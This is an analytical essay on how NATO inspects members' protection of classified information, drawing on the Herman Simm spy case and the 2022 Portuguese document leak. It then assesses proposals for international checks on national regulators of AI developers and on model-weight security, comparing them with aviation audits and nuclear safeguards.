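NATO keeps its inspection reports secret, so outsiders mostly learn how well a member protects classified information when some of it leaks. Two leaks are public in some detail. In 2008 Estonian police arrested the official who had run the country's system for protecting NATO's secrets, and in 2022 American intelligence officers reportedly found NATO documents from Portugal's armed forces on sale online. Nobody has said publicly that an inspection uncovered either leak.

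### The head of security in Tallinn

Herman Simm served for 25 years in Soviet Estonia's police force and was an informant for the KGB, the Soviet security service, from 1985 to 1991. He became independent Estonia's national police chief in December 1994 but lost the post in May 1995. That summer he began spying for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and in August Estonia's Ministry of Defence hired him.

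Simm claimed that an old KGB acquaintance had found him on holiday in Tunisia and threatened to expose his past (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010, *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, Der Spiegel). The Estonian Security Police, the country's counterintelligence service, did not believe he had been blackmailed. Its *Annual Review 2008* attributes his treason to resentment at losing his police job, a craving for recognition, and money. The review also lists his posts at the ministry.

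| Dates | Simm's post |
|---|---|
| August 1995 – August 1996 | Head of the information analysis bureau |
| August 1996 – January 2001 | Head of the service that maintained state secrets |
| February 2001 – May 2004 | Head of the department that protected state secrets |
| June 2004 – November 2006 | Head of the security department and national security authority |
| November 2006 – March 2008 | Adviser |

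Estonia joined NATO in March 2004. As national security authority, Simm exchanged classified information with NATO and the European Union and issued the certificates that Estonian officials needed to see it. He also did background checks, which required him to answer up to 60 questions about a candidate, including any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. He photographed documents and passed them to his Russian handlers on business trips and holidays. The Security Police traced their meetings to 15 countries.

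It is unclear what first made investigators suspicious. The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, with help from German and American services. They later thanked members of the public who had reported approaches by Simm's second handler, a Russian posing as a Portuguese businessman. The police arrested Simm on 19 September, although early press reports gave the date as the 21st.

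On 25 February 2009 the Harju County Court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to 12 years and 6 months in prison, close to the maximum of 15 years. It also ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about $1.6 million) in damages. A plea agreement kept the proceedings short and limited the number of people who had to see the secret evidence. In 2019 a court in Tartu found him eligible for parole, according to the Associated Press (2019).

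### How much he gave away

Investigators established that Simm had collected at least 386 classified documents for the SVR.

| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Foreign states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 |

The press often gave a much higher number. HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009), for example, reported that investigators put the total at nearly 3,000. The investigators had also counted at least 2,908 documents that the ministry had marked for internal use but not classified as state secrets, which probably explains most of the difference.

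NATO assessed the damage in a classified 141-page report. According to Schmid and Ulrich, who quote from it, the report called Simm the spy who was "most damaging in Alliance history". He had been able to see most of the classified NATO documents Estonia received after joining, and had supposedly handed over thousands of them, including some on how NATO bought, installed and used its encryption systems. The report also expressed particular concern about his attendance at annual security conferences at NATO's military headquarters in Mons and at two conferences on counterespionage.

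The director of the Security Police, Raivo Aeg, was much calmer, telling Estonian television there had been "no irreversible catastrophe" and that nobody would have to rebuild any system from scratch. Lobjakas (2009), in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*, added that the allies with the largest intelligence services carefully filter what they give to NATO, which would have limited what Simm could steal.

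Some of this disagreement arises because the assessments had different purposes. A prosecutor has to prove that Simm took a particular document. NATO has to decide which plans and encryption keys to change, so it is safer for it to assume that he copied everything he could reach. Aeg also had a reason to play down the damage, because his service had vetted Simm and taken 13 years to catch him.

The most alarming and least clear claim comes from Schmid and Ulrich, who write that attendees at a 2006 conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum received a CD naming every known or suspected Russian spying for NATO. But officials told Lobjakas that Simm had not exposed any agents. It would be very strange to give a roomful of officials a list of NATO's own sources, so the CD more likely named people suspected of spying on NATO.

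### When the host is the spy

Simm very probably met NATO's inspectors, although neither the Security Police nor Schmid and Ulrich mention a meeting. Before Estonia joined, experts found that its system for protecting state secrets met NATO's requirements. These experts were probably from the NOS, which surveys candidates, though the Security Police do not name them. For the last three years before accession, Simm, a Russian agent, headed the department that protected state secrets, so he probably helped Estonia pass its survey.

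He had good reason to do so, because allies send more documents to a country with a good report and have less cause to look closely at its officials. The Security Police described Simm as careful, punctual and demanding in his everyday work. An inspector would want these qualities in the head of a national authority, and they also suited the SVR.

If an NOS team went to Tallinn in 2005, Simm would have agreed the programme with them, answered their questions about how Estonia vetted its officials and driven them to the registries. Like the official who photographed the plan in the Danish example, he had a valid clearance and probably a plausible reason for reading what he stole. The evidence against him was elsewhere, for instance in a pill container with a false bottom that his handler had given him for hiding memory cards.

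The inspection could even have done harm, because Simm would have received the team's findings. A list of Estonian ministries that never read their computer logs, for example, would have been as useful to Russia as many of the documents he photographed. If the NOS had sent members full reports on one another, he could have passed those on too.

Inspectors can still ask who checks the person in charge. In Estonia the answer would have reassured them, because the Security Police did the vetting and did not answer to Simm. But when he joined the ministry, the law gave the police only ten days for a check. An inspector who read that law could reasonably have objected that this was too short for a man with 25 years in the Soviet militia. The KGB left lists of its officers and agents in Latvia and Lithuania but not in Estonia, so a longer check might not have caught him either.

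Simm's wealth might have been a better clue. Lobjakas reported that Simm owned about half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings and took frequent holidays, and that the authorities asked no questions about it. An inspector could ask whether vetting officers check people's finances between clearances, and whether they check the head of the authority as well as the clerks.

Limiting what the head of security can read would also help. Someone who makes sure that a ministry locks up its war plans rarely needs to read them. If a head of security opened 300 operational documents in a year, an inspector could see this in access records kept outside his department and ask why.

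Estonia has since moved the role of national security authority from the Ministry of Defence to its Foreign Intelligence Service, which says it took over in January 2017. An intelligence service probably watches its own staff more closely than a ministry does, but leaks can still happen. Aldrich Ames, for example, sold secrets to Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the CIA.

### Documents for sale

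In August 2022 the US embassy in Lisbon told Prime Minister António Costa that American intelligence had found hundreds of documents for sale on the dark web. NATO had sent the documents to Portugal marked secret or confidential. This account comes from the newspaper Diário de Notícias, as relayed in Portugal Resident's *Hundreds of NATO documents sent to Portugal discovered for sale on dark web*, and relies largely on unnamed sources.

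The intruders had apparently taken the documents from computers of the Armed Forces General Staff, mainly ones used by military intelligence, and from the defence ministry's directorate for resources. Portugal had a secure military communications system, SICOM, for such documents. A preliminary investigation suggested that staff had broken the rules by receiving and forwarding classified documents over ordinary lines instead. Other sources described a long attack that used programs built to search for such documents and that the armed forces could not have detected.

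Both descriptions could be right. A skilled intruder may well have been impossible to detect on the General Staff's ordinary computers, but would probably have found far less there if the staff had used SICOM. Describing the intrusion as undetectable is more comfortable for the armed forces, since it means no one is to blame for missing it.

NATO wanted explanations and guarantees from the Portuguese government. The prime minister's office took charge of the case and planned to send Vice-Admiral Gameiro Marques, who was responsible for the classified information Portugal received, to meet the NOS in Brussels. Portugal's national security office and two intelligence services were investigating. On 13 September public prosecutors opened their own inquiry, according to RTP Madeira, and the Attorney General's Office confirmed it in a statement quoted by Proto Thema. Opposition parties asked to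 question the defence minister and the head of the national security office in parliament, and one of their members accused the governing Socialists of obstruction.

The prosecutors' inquiry mattered because the national security office, which was also helping to investigate the leak, was responsible for making sure that the armed forces protected these documents. Nothing suggests that the office acted improperly. But if it had overlooked the use of ordinary lines for years, it would have had some reason to emphasise the attackers' skill.

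Portugal was also starting to spend more on cyber defence. In an order dated 5 August, the defence minister set aside €11.5 million for cyber-defence training and consulting from 2022 to 2030, or about €1.3 million a year. The minister may have been responding to the American warning, but the order could equally have been planned for months. In 2021 the armed forces had spent only about 30% of their cyber-defence budget.

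Portugal learned of the theft partly by luck, because the thieves offered the documents for sale. A foreign intelligence service that stole them for its own use would have had no reason to advertise them, and Portugal might still not know about the theft.

### What the NOS does after a loss

Under NATO's security policy, the NOS coordinates investigations into lost or compromised information with the national authorities. It also gives those authorities any adverse information it comes across about their nationals.

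The NOS can't arrest suspects or seize their laptops, so it depends on the national police for much of the evidence. After Simm's arrest, several teams from NATO and the EU flew to Tallinn. *Estonian Spy Scandal Shakes NATO and EU* (Stark, 2008) reported that the NOS led their investigation. Meanwhile, the Security Police pursued the criminal case and worked with NATO partners to assess the damage. The Estonians needed enough proof to convict Simm, while the allies needed to know as soon as possible which of their secrets the Russians had.

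Registry inspections may be most valuable at this point, even though they could not have stopped Simm. If the registers were accurate, the teams could list every document he had handled, and each originator could decide what to change. Norway, for example, could check whether its sonar report was on the list. If the registers had many gaps, NATO would have to assume that he had seen everything sent to Estonia, and might replace equipment or rewrite plans that the Russians had never learned about.

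The rule on adverse information works badly when the national authority is the problem. Suppose that in 2005 someone at a NATO conference had seen Simm photographing papers in an empty room and told the NOS. Following the rule literally, the NOS would have reported this to Estonia's national security authority, which Simm headed. A sensible director would have gone to the Security Police or the Estonian ambassador instead. But if the report had described only an unnamed Estonian with a camera, the director might well have asked Simm to look into it. NATO could avoid this by keeping a second contact in each country, outside the national security authority.

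### What a periodic visit could have caught

Inspectors have a good chance of finding some kinds of failure and almost none of finding others.

| Failure | Example | Chance that a periodic inspection finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The country has no proper procedure | Belgium's security authority lacked legal powers over buildings and computer systems | Good; inspectors raised it repeatedly |
| Staff ignore the procedure between visits | Portuguese staff reportedly sent classified documents over ordinary lines | Fair for a habit that leaves records, poor for an occasional lapse |
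| A trusted insider steals information | Simm photographed documents he was allowed to see | Very poor |
| An outsider breaks into a network | Thieves copied documents from Portuguese military computers | Poor, though inspectors can notice weak defences |

If Portuguese staff regularly used ordinary lines, an inspector could have noticed by comparing the registry's list of documents received electronically with the secure system's traffic logs. If the registry listed 200 documents for the year and the logs recorded 150 arriving, the other 50 must have come some other way. She could also have asked a few officers to show her how they would forward a NATO SECRET paper to a colleague that afternoon. People often use an insecure line because the secure one is slow or in another building, and they may say so openly if nobody has ever objected.

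A single careless person is much harder for inspectors to find. In 2008 Estonian investigators completed a case against an officer serving with NATO's force in Afghanistan. They suspected him of sending classified information by unencrypted email to someone not authorised to see it, and of leaving classified papers on his desk. An inspector from Brussels would have had to visit while the papers were out. His commander or a colleague could have noticed them at any time, so training the people around him would probably have helped more than another inspection.

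Inspectors would probably not have found the intruder on the Portuguese network either. But they could have asked the armed forces how much of the cyber-defence budget they had spent, and why it was only 30%. The answer might have shown that the armed forces had not hired the people who were supposed to look for intruders.

### Judging inspections by known leaks

After Simm's conviction, the head of the Estonian parliament's defence committee called it a good sign that the security services and their processes had found him, according to The Irish Times' *Estonian spy jailed for passing information to Russia*. A critic could reply that a Russian agent had run the system for years under those processes. NATO's pre-accession check may still have been correct. The Security Police found no substantial breaches of the rules for protecting state secrets in 2008, the year they arrested Simm, so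 a country can follow its procedures well and still lose hundreds of documents to one man.

Counting known leaks doesn't show whether inspections prevent them, because nobody knows how many leaks remain undiscovered. Suppose, to use invented figures, that NATO's members would suffer 20 serious leaks in a decade without inspections, and that one in ten would become public. Suppose also that inspections prevent half of the leaks but make national authorities better at noticing the rest, so that one in five becomes public. Outsiders would see two leaks in either case, even though inspections had prevented ten.

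There is also no comparison group, because the NOS's mandate covers every member. Comparing members with each other is unfair to those that look hard and admit what they find. The Security Police said they had been unusually open about Simm, which is one reason his case is so well known. Another country may have had a spy in the same job and never caught him, or caught him and quietly arranged his retirement.

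NATO could publish a few useful figures without naming countries or revealing how the thefts were done. The most useful would be the number of confirmed losses each year, broken down by how they were discovered: through a registry's own count, a national inspection, an NOS visit, a police investigation or a warning from an ally. A rise in the total might only mean that members had become better at noticing losses. But if most losses were discovered through warnings from allies, as the Portuguese one was, the routine checks would look weak whatever the total.

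For each loss, NATO could also record how long it went unnoticed, whether an inspector had visited the site in the previous two years, and whether the inspector had reported the fault that later caused the loss. If inspectors had usually reported the fault, the problem would be getting governments to act, but if they had usually visited and missed it, NATO would need to change how it inspects.

The NOS could estimate how many faults its inspectors miss with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a national team and an NOS team inspect the same sites separately. The national team finds 30 faults, the NOS team finds 20, and ten are on both lists, so the NOS team found a third of the national team's faults. If it also found a third of the faults the national team missed, its 20 faults are a third of the total, which is about 60. Together the teams found 40, so both missed about 20.

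The estimate of 60 is reliable only if the teams don't share their results beforehand and all faults are about equally easy to find. Some faults are harder for everyone to find, so the true total would probably be higher. The estimate would not include a spy like Simm, because neither team would have a real chance of finding him.

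## 2023 to 2026: proposals for checking how other states oversee AI developers

NATO's inspectors concentrate on the national authorities that supervise ministries and firms. The closest published proposal for AI takes much the same approach. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested "jurisdictional certification", in which an international body would certify that countries, not companies, meet minimum standards for regulating AI.

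The proposals are modelled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well governments fight money laundering. They do not list NATO as a model. Nobody else appears to have publicly proposed NATO's inspections as a model for AI, so the comparison has had less scrutiny than the one with aviation.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

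Under the plan, states with leading AI industries would first create agencies to license developers and would help other states build similar ones. A group of states would then set up an International AI Organization, which would write minimum standards with the regulators and certify countries that met them. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that its regulator could reliably enforce them. The organization would probably also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force does against 11 outcomes, because a government can pass a good law without enforcing it.

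Trager and colleagues thought the scheme could work with many standards. In the version they sketched, countries would license models, developers and data centres.

| What needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training | The developer describes the project to the regulator in advance and takes required measures against copying of the model weights |
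| An AI developer | A set amount of computing power | The company shows that its systems are secure and documents its past compliance |
| A data centre | More than 1,000 high-end chips | The operator has strong cybersecurity, turns away unlicensed developers and reports who is training frontier models |

A regulator would therefore have to enforce the protection of model weights, among other things. If France wanted to keep its certificate, the organization's assessors might go to the French regulator, pick a licensed developer, and ask how the regulator had made sure that nobody could copy the company's weights. If the file contained only the company's own assurance, the assessors could conclude, without visiting the company, that the regulator was doing its job badly.

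Smaller countries might not be able to afford such a regulator. If a government asked, the organization could monitor that country's firms directly and leave the penalties to the government. Direct monitoring might also make the results more credible. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its work to lift inspections, saying that people would have less faith in a sign that said the owner of the house had inspected the lift.

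For countries with leading developers, however, the paper proposed keeping international staff away from the companies. Anyone who checks the safety of a new model may learn how the company trained it, and could take that knowledge to a competitor or another government. Leaving close supervision to the home state reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the people who write the standards also need to understand the technology. If a company discovers how to train models with a tenth of the computing power, for example, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations becomes far too high, but explaining why would reveal the discovery. The organization could accept a state's recommendation without the explanation, although according to the paper, other states would find this less convincing.

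### Trade as the penalty

A NATO member that ignores an inspector's recommendation may suffer no obvious consequence. Trager and colleagues proposed restricting trade with uncertified countries. Certified states would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to that country.

In the strongest version, a state could keep its own certificate only if its laws included these restrictions. Countries often fail to punish one another for breaking agreements because each would prefer that another bear the cost. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a government that did not want to impose it would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement could also collapse quickly, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

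The import ban would be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car's brakes whether an engineer designed them with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls to need further development. Controls on chips are more practical, because few companies make the most advanced ones.

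A bigger problem is that trade pressure would be weakest against the countries whose oversight matters most. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI, reported in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China has about 15%. If other countries shut out American AI because they disapproved of American regulation, they would probably hurt themselves more than the United States. American developers want foreign customers, so they might lobby Washington to accept certification, but a small country hoping to buy chips would feel the pressure much sooner.

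### What aviation audits have achieved

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has audited governments since 1999. According to ICAO's published FAQ, its auditors examine the national authority that is supposed to supervise airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves. By January 2025 the audit programme had reached 187 of ICAO's 193 member states.

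Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions from 2022 to 2024. A state's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to it. A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to a state and 525 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 75%. When auditors can't get enough evidence on a question, the state fails it.

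ICAO can also demand information between visits, and a state that doesn't reply properly can receive an adverse finding for that alone. States have agreed to this in a memorandum of understanding with ICAO. The published NATO rules give the NATO Office of Security no comparable power.

ICAO's audit results are much less secret than NATO's inspection results. Anyone can compare countries' scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. If auditors find that a state is creating an immediate danger by letting an airline fly without meeting minimum requirements, ICAO gives the technical details to every member state. ICAO can't ground the airline, but member states can keep it out of their countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, and can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States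 if its authority doesn't. These bans, which individual governments impose, are close to the trade penalty that Trager and colleagues wanted for AI.

Among the 159 states in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average score rose modestly, from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024.

| What the state has to do | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
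|---|---|---|
| Pass an aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Issue detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Set up and fund its authorities | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Employ qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Give staff guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| License and approve operators properly | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Keep watching them afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Get safety problems resolved | 55.1 | 57.1 |

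Scores for setting up a system (the top five rows) rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores for using it (the bottom three) rose by only 3.7. The most likely explanation is that a government finds it easier to pass a regulation or hire inspectors than to make an airline fix a fault. But some improvements in practice may be missing from the figures, because ICAO can check a new regulation from its headquarters in Montreal but usually has to travel to see whether anyone enforces it. An assessor of AI regulators would probably face both problems.

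Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in a 2023 audit to 91.45% after a visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, a news report. ICAO had sent a team in 2026 to confirm that Nigeria had corrected faults the 2023 audit had found, not to carry out a new audit. After a visit of this kind, the score is much more likely to rise than fall.

Repeat audits show that a country's oversight can get worse as well as better. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that the audits improve oversight. They may well do so, but if the effects lasted, scores would not have fallen in more than four out of ten repeat audits. Scores may fall because staff leave, budgets shrink, or a ministry that worked hard before one audit relaxes after it.

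ICAO also struggles to visit states often enough. It reports 36 audits for 2022–2024, alongside smaller activities such as workshops and checks on corrected faults. At that rate it would take about 16 years to audit all 193 members. ICAO told its assembly that states asked to postpone ten activities in those three years. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven postponements and only 20 completed activities in 2025. Auditors identified 2,862 faults that year and closed 985. A published score can mislead people if the audit behind it is ten years old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the audits in February 2026, said in the same newsletter that ICAO should explore time limits for old results, although it had made no decision.

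It is even harder to tell whether the audits make flying safer. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection that holds the accident rate at its lowest level from 1975 to 1999 while traffic grows. There were far fewer accidents than projected. But the projection assumes that aircraft, training and navigation would have stopped improving in 1999, which nobody would have expected even without audits. ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as its audit programme. Since ICAO has audited almost every country, there is no good comparison group, and NATO's inspections are hard to judge for the same reason.

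### Checking the computers themselves

Certification depends heavily on regulators telling the truth. Foreign assessors could probably detect a regulator that never read its own files. They would find it harder to detect a government that had told its regulator to hide a training run, because the files could still look excellent. Researchers who worry about this kind of cheating want outsiders to check data centres, chips or computations directly.

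In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assumed that either side might use all the resources of a state to cheat. Inspectors would start by finding the chips. They would visit data centres, count the chips that the country had declared, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. For future chips, inspectors might instead estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, although a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses.

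Counting chips fails if enough of them never reach a declared data centre. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each cost about $30,000, that is more than 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about this many chips could train a large model together over a network, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

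Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing, and one method is to account for their time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares jobs that used 6.9 million of them, and inspectors repeat a sample of these jobs in another data centre that both governments trust. If the results match, at most about 300,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needed 5 million. However, two rival governments would first have to agree on a data centre that neither could secretly control.

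Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, so that groups of 128 could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not have to see the company's code.

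*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combined ideas like these into six layers of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a government trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

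Much of the verification system that Baker and colleagues describe doesn't exist yet. They say a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to make tamper-proof chips. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else.

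These methods would mostly show what a country's computers were doing. They would reveal less about whether its developers protect their model weights from theft, which is closer to what NATO's inspectors check for classified documents. Scher and Thiergart come closest to addressing this by suggesting that strong security keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which would then be closely monitored. That monitoring would not detect a stolen copy running elsewhere, so a foreign government relying on this arrangement would need evidence that the security worked, which counting chips would not provide.

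Whether to check regulators or computers depends largely on what a government fears. An ally's regulator is more likely to be careless or understaffed than deceptive, and a visit to its offices could reveal either problem at fairly little expense. A rival might deceive its visitors, in which case only direct checks of computers would be of much use. Direct checks are also a greater burden on the host. Trager and colleagues thought inspectors could learn valuable secrets from a developer. Baker and colleagues hope that sealed devices could do the analysis without revealing any secrets, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would withstand a determined state.

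Governments could also combine the two approaches. A national regulator could count chips and read power meters in its own country, where the law gives it access. Foreign assessors could then ask to see the readings and compare a few of them with what the regulator had told its allies.

### Nuclear safeguards use both

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has checked states' accounts of their nuclear material against its own measurements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to keep these accounts and let the agency verify them.

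Suppose a national authority reports that a fuel plant holds 500 drums of uranium. IAEA inspectors compare the report with the plant's own books, count the drums, weigh some of them and take samples to test whether the contents match the labels. They leave seals and cameras to monitor the drums until the next visit. A competent national authority saves the inspectors much work, because most of its figures will be right, but they don't have to rely on its figures for any particular drum. They are there mainly to find out whether any uranium is missing, whereas NATO's inspectors are there to judge the national authority.

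Inspectors can't find material by checking accounts that omit it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then became more willing to use intelligence from its members. According to Trager and colleagues, it kept its own ability to judge this intelligence, limited the number of staff who could see it and punished leaks. Many states also accepted a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors of AI chips would probably need similar help to find smuggled chips.

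A country can count its chips, as it can measure its uranium, and will have less of either after a theft. But a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector who found the file still in the data centre could not tell whether anyone had stolen it. She would have to check who had access to it and how much data had left the building, as she would with a classified document that someone might have photographed. If a developer has published its weights, there is no secret left to protect. Gomes, who is particularly concerned with models whose weights are public, proposes putting safeguards into the chips that run them, and argues for an international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's.

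The politics of IAEA inspections may be harder to copy than the accounting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and the five nuclear powers it recognises were content to see everyone else inspected. For AI, other governments would most want to inspect the countries with the leading developers, which are powerful enough to refuse. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but two of those countries have vetoes there. Trager and colleagues also note a widespread belief that some states have used the agency to learn nuclear secrets, which would give the leading AI countries another reason to refuse.

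### Which authorities could outsiders review?

Jurisdictional certification requires a national regulator whose oversight can be certified. In 2026, few countries have a regulator with clear powers over how frontier AI developers protect their model weights.

The European Union comes closest. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. Developers of such models must protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. Reviewers could ask the Commission which developers it had questioned about security, who had read the answers and what had happened next. But most leading developers keep their staff and computers outside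 the EU, so the Commission has to judge their security largely from a distance.

The United States, which has most of those developers, would be harder to review. Its federal government has a voluntary accord with leading companies, which no regulator can enforce. Some states have gone further, including California, which passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. A reviewer could visit Sacramento and ask officials how they check these statements, but those officials could not account for a data centre in Texas.

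Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models and probably know more about them than most regulators do. But Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so the institute depends on developers' cooperation. On a scale like ICAO's, Britain would score well for qualified staff and badly for legal powers.

China's regulators have much more power over companies. Firms that offer generative AI to the public generally have to register their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which pays particular attention to the content of the models' output. A foreign reviewer might find that the agency checks output thoroughly and still learn little about how Chinese developers protect their model weights. The Chinese government also seems unlikely to invite such a reviewer.

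The most sensitive uses of AI are the hardest to review. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that companies supply only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in many of the countries it covers, and left defence out of its count because governments often regulate it through unpublished rules. One defence ministry may have strict secret instructions for guarding a developer's model weights and another may have none, but outsiders could not tell which from the public record.

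## Testing the NATO design on national oversight of AI laboratories

To copy NATO's arrangement, a group of states would first agree on minimum standards for protecting model weights. Each state would set up an authority to enforce the standards and inspect laboratories and data centres under national law. A joint office would periodically visit each authority, read its files and check a few sites. No group of states has built such a system, although some parts exist in draft.

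### Agreeing on a standard

NATO grades its secrets by the harm that disclosure would do, whereas specialists in AI security have mostly graded defences by the attackers they should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels. At level 1 a company can probably keep out amateurs, and at level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 most routine operations by the leading intelligence services. Level 5 might withstand an operation to which one of those services gave top priority. The report covers 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

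The levels make a reviewer's job more manageable by specifying the attacker, since whether a laboratory is secure depends on who is attacking it. But the report recommended only preliminary benchmarks for reaching each level, and an inspector needs more exact ones.

The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5 from a non-profit task force that took advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. National inspectors could check many of its requirements much as they check a NATO registry.

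| Requirement in the draft | What a national inspector could check |
|---|---|
| The weights stay in an "enclave", an isolated network inside a single building | Whether any computer outside the enclave can open them |
| A physical limit restricts how fast data can leave the enclave | The speed of every outgoing link |
| Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one is a designated custodian | Whether the logs show any operation with only one approval |
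| At least two authorised people are present in the most secure areas at all times | Door records, compared with the staff rota |
| The company vets its staff again every 13 to 18 months, and those with the most access most often | The dates of the last two checks on each custodian |

The draft is written for companies that want to protect themselves, so governments would have to change it in at least two places. It lets the company decide which of its models need level 5, and it makes the company's own security chief or site manager the accreditation authority for the building. NATO's computer rules keep accreditation separate from the people who build and run a system. If the AI version didn't do the same, the joint office would be checking a national authority that relied on companies' assessments of themselves.

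No laboratory is likely to pass yet. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues write that current AI chips lack some of the protection that level requires. States that began reviews in 2027 might therefore require level 3 everywhere and separately check whether companies were preparing for higher levels. Chip makers need years to design new security features, so an inspector could learn a lot about these preparations from a company's chip orders.

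NATO's members agreed on written rules before they had a permanent inspectorate, but the rules and the inspectorate developed together to some extent. Surveys in several member countries helped NATO rewrite its rules in 1951. States with AI laboratories could make a round of trial visits, without ratings, to find out which requirements an inspector can check. They would still need some common text first, because reviewers would otherwise tend to recommend their own country's practices, as the Americans and British did in the Tripartite Group.

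### The national authority and its visitors

Suppose Canada set up an AI security authority. (The authority and all figures below are invented.) By law, every site that stores a frontier model's weights must register with the authority. Its inspectors can enter without the company's consent, order repairs and, in a serious case, make the company move the weights elsewhere. They visit each site at least once every 24 months.

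A government authority could vet laboratory staff better than their employers can. Under the draft standard, companies would have employees fill in a form modelled on the one for US government clearances, but could check the answers only against sources legally open to private firms. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the attackers they have in mind. Canadian officials could also check police and intelligence files. Vetting a researcher who had spent most of her life abroad would be harder, because they would need her home country's help. NATO members have promised one another such help, but a laboratory may well recruit from countries that have not.

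The joint office sends three reviewers to Ottawa. They first compare the authority's list of sites with records that other organisations keep, such as those of large new electricity connections and AI chip imports. If a data centre with 20,000 chips is missing from the list, they have found a serious fault before visiting any site. They then read the latest inspection reports, pick out faults that the authority has recorded as corrected, and visit some of the sites to check whether the companies corrected them.

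Canada has 20 sites, and two of them have serious faults that the authority has missed. The reviewers have time to visit four. They could choose four sites from 20 in C(20,4) = 4,845 ways, and C(18,4) = 3,060 of these contain only sound sites. If they choose at random, the probability that they reach at least one deficient site is therefore

1 − C(18,4)/C(20,4) = 1 − 3,060/4,845 ≈ 37%.

If the host steers reviewers only to sound sites, they have no chance of visiting a bad one. Even a little steering lowers the chance considerably. If the authority does know about one of the two bad sites, and may exclude one site from the draw for operational reasons, the chance falls to 4 in 19, or about 21%. Reviewers could discourage this by automatically putting any excluded site on the next list, so that the host can postpone a visit but not cancel it.

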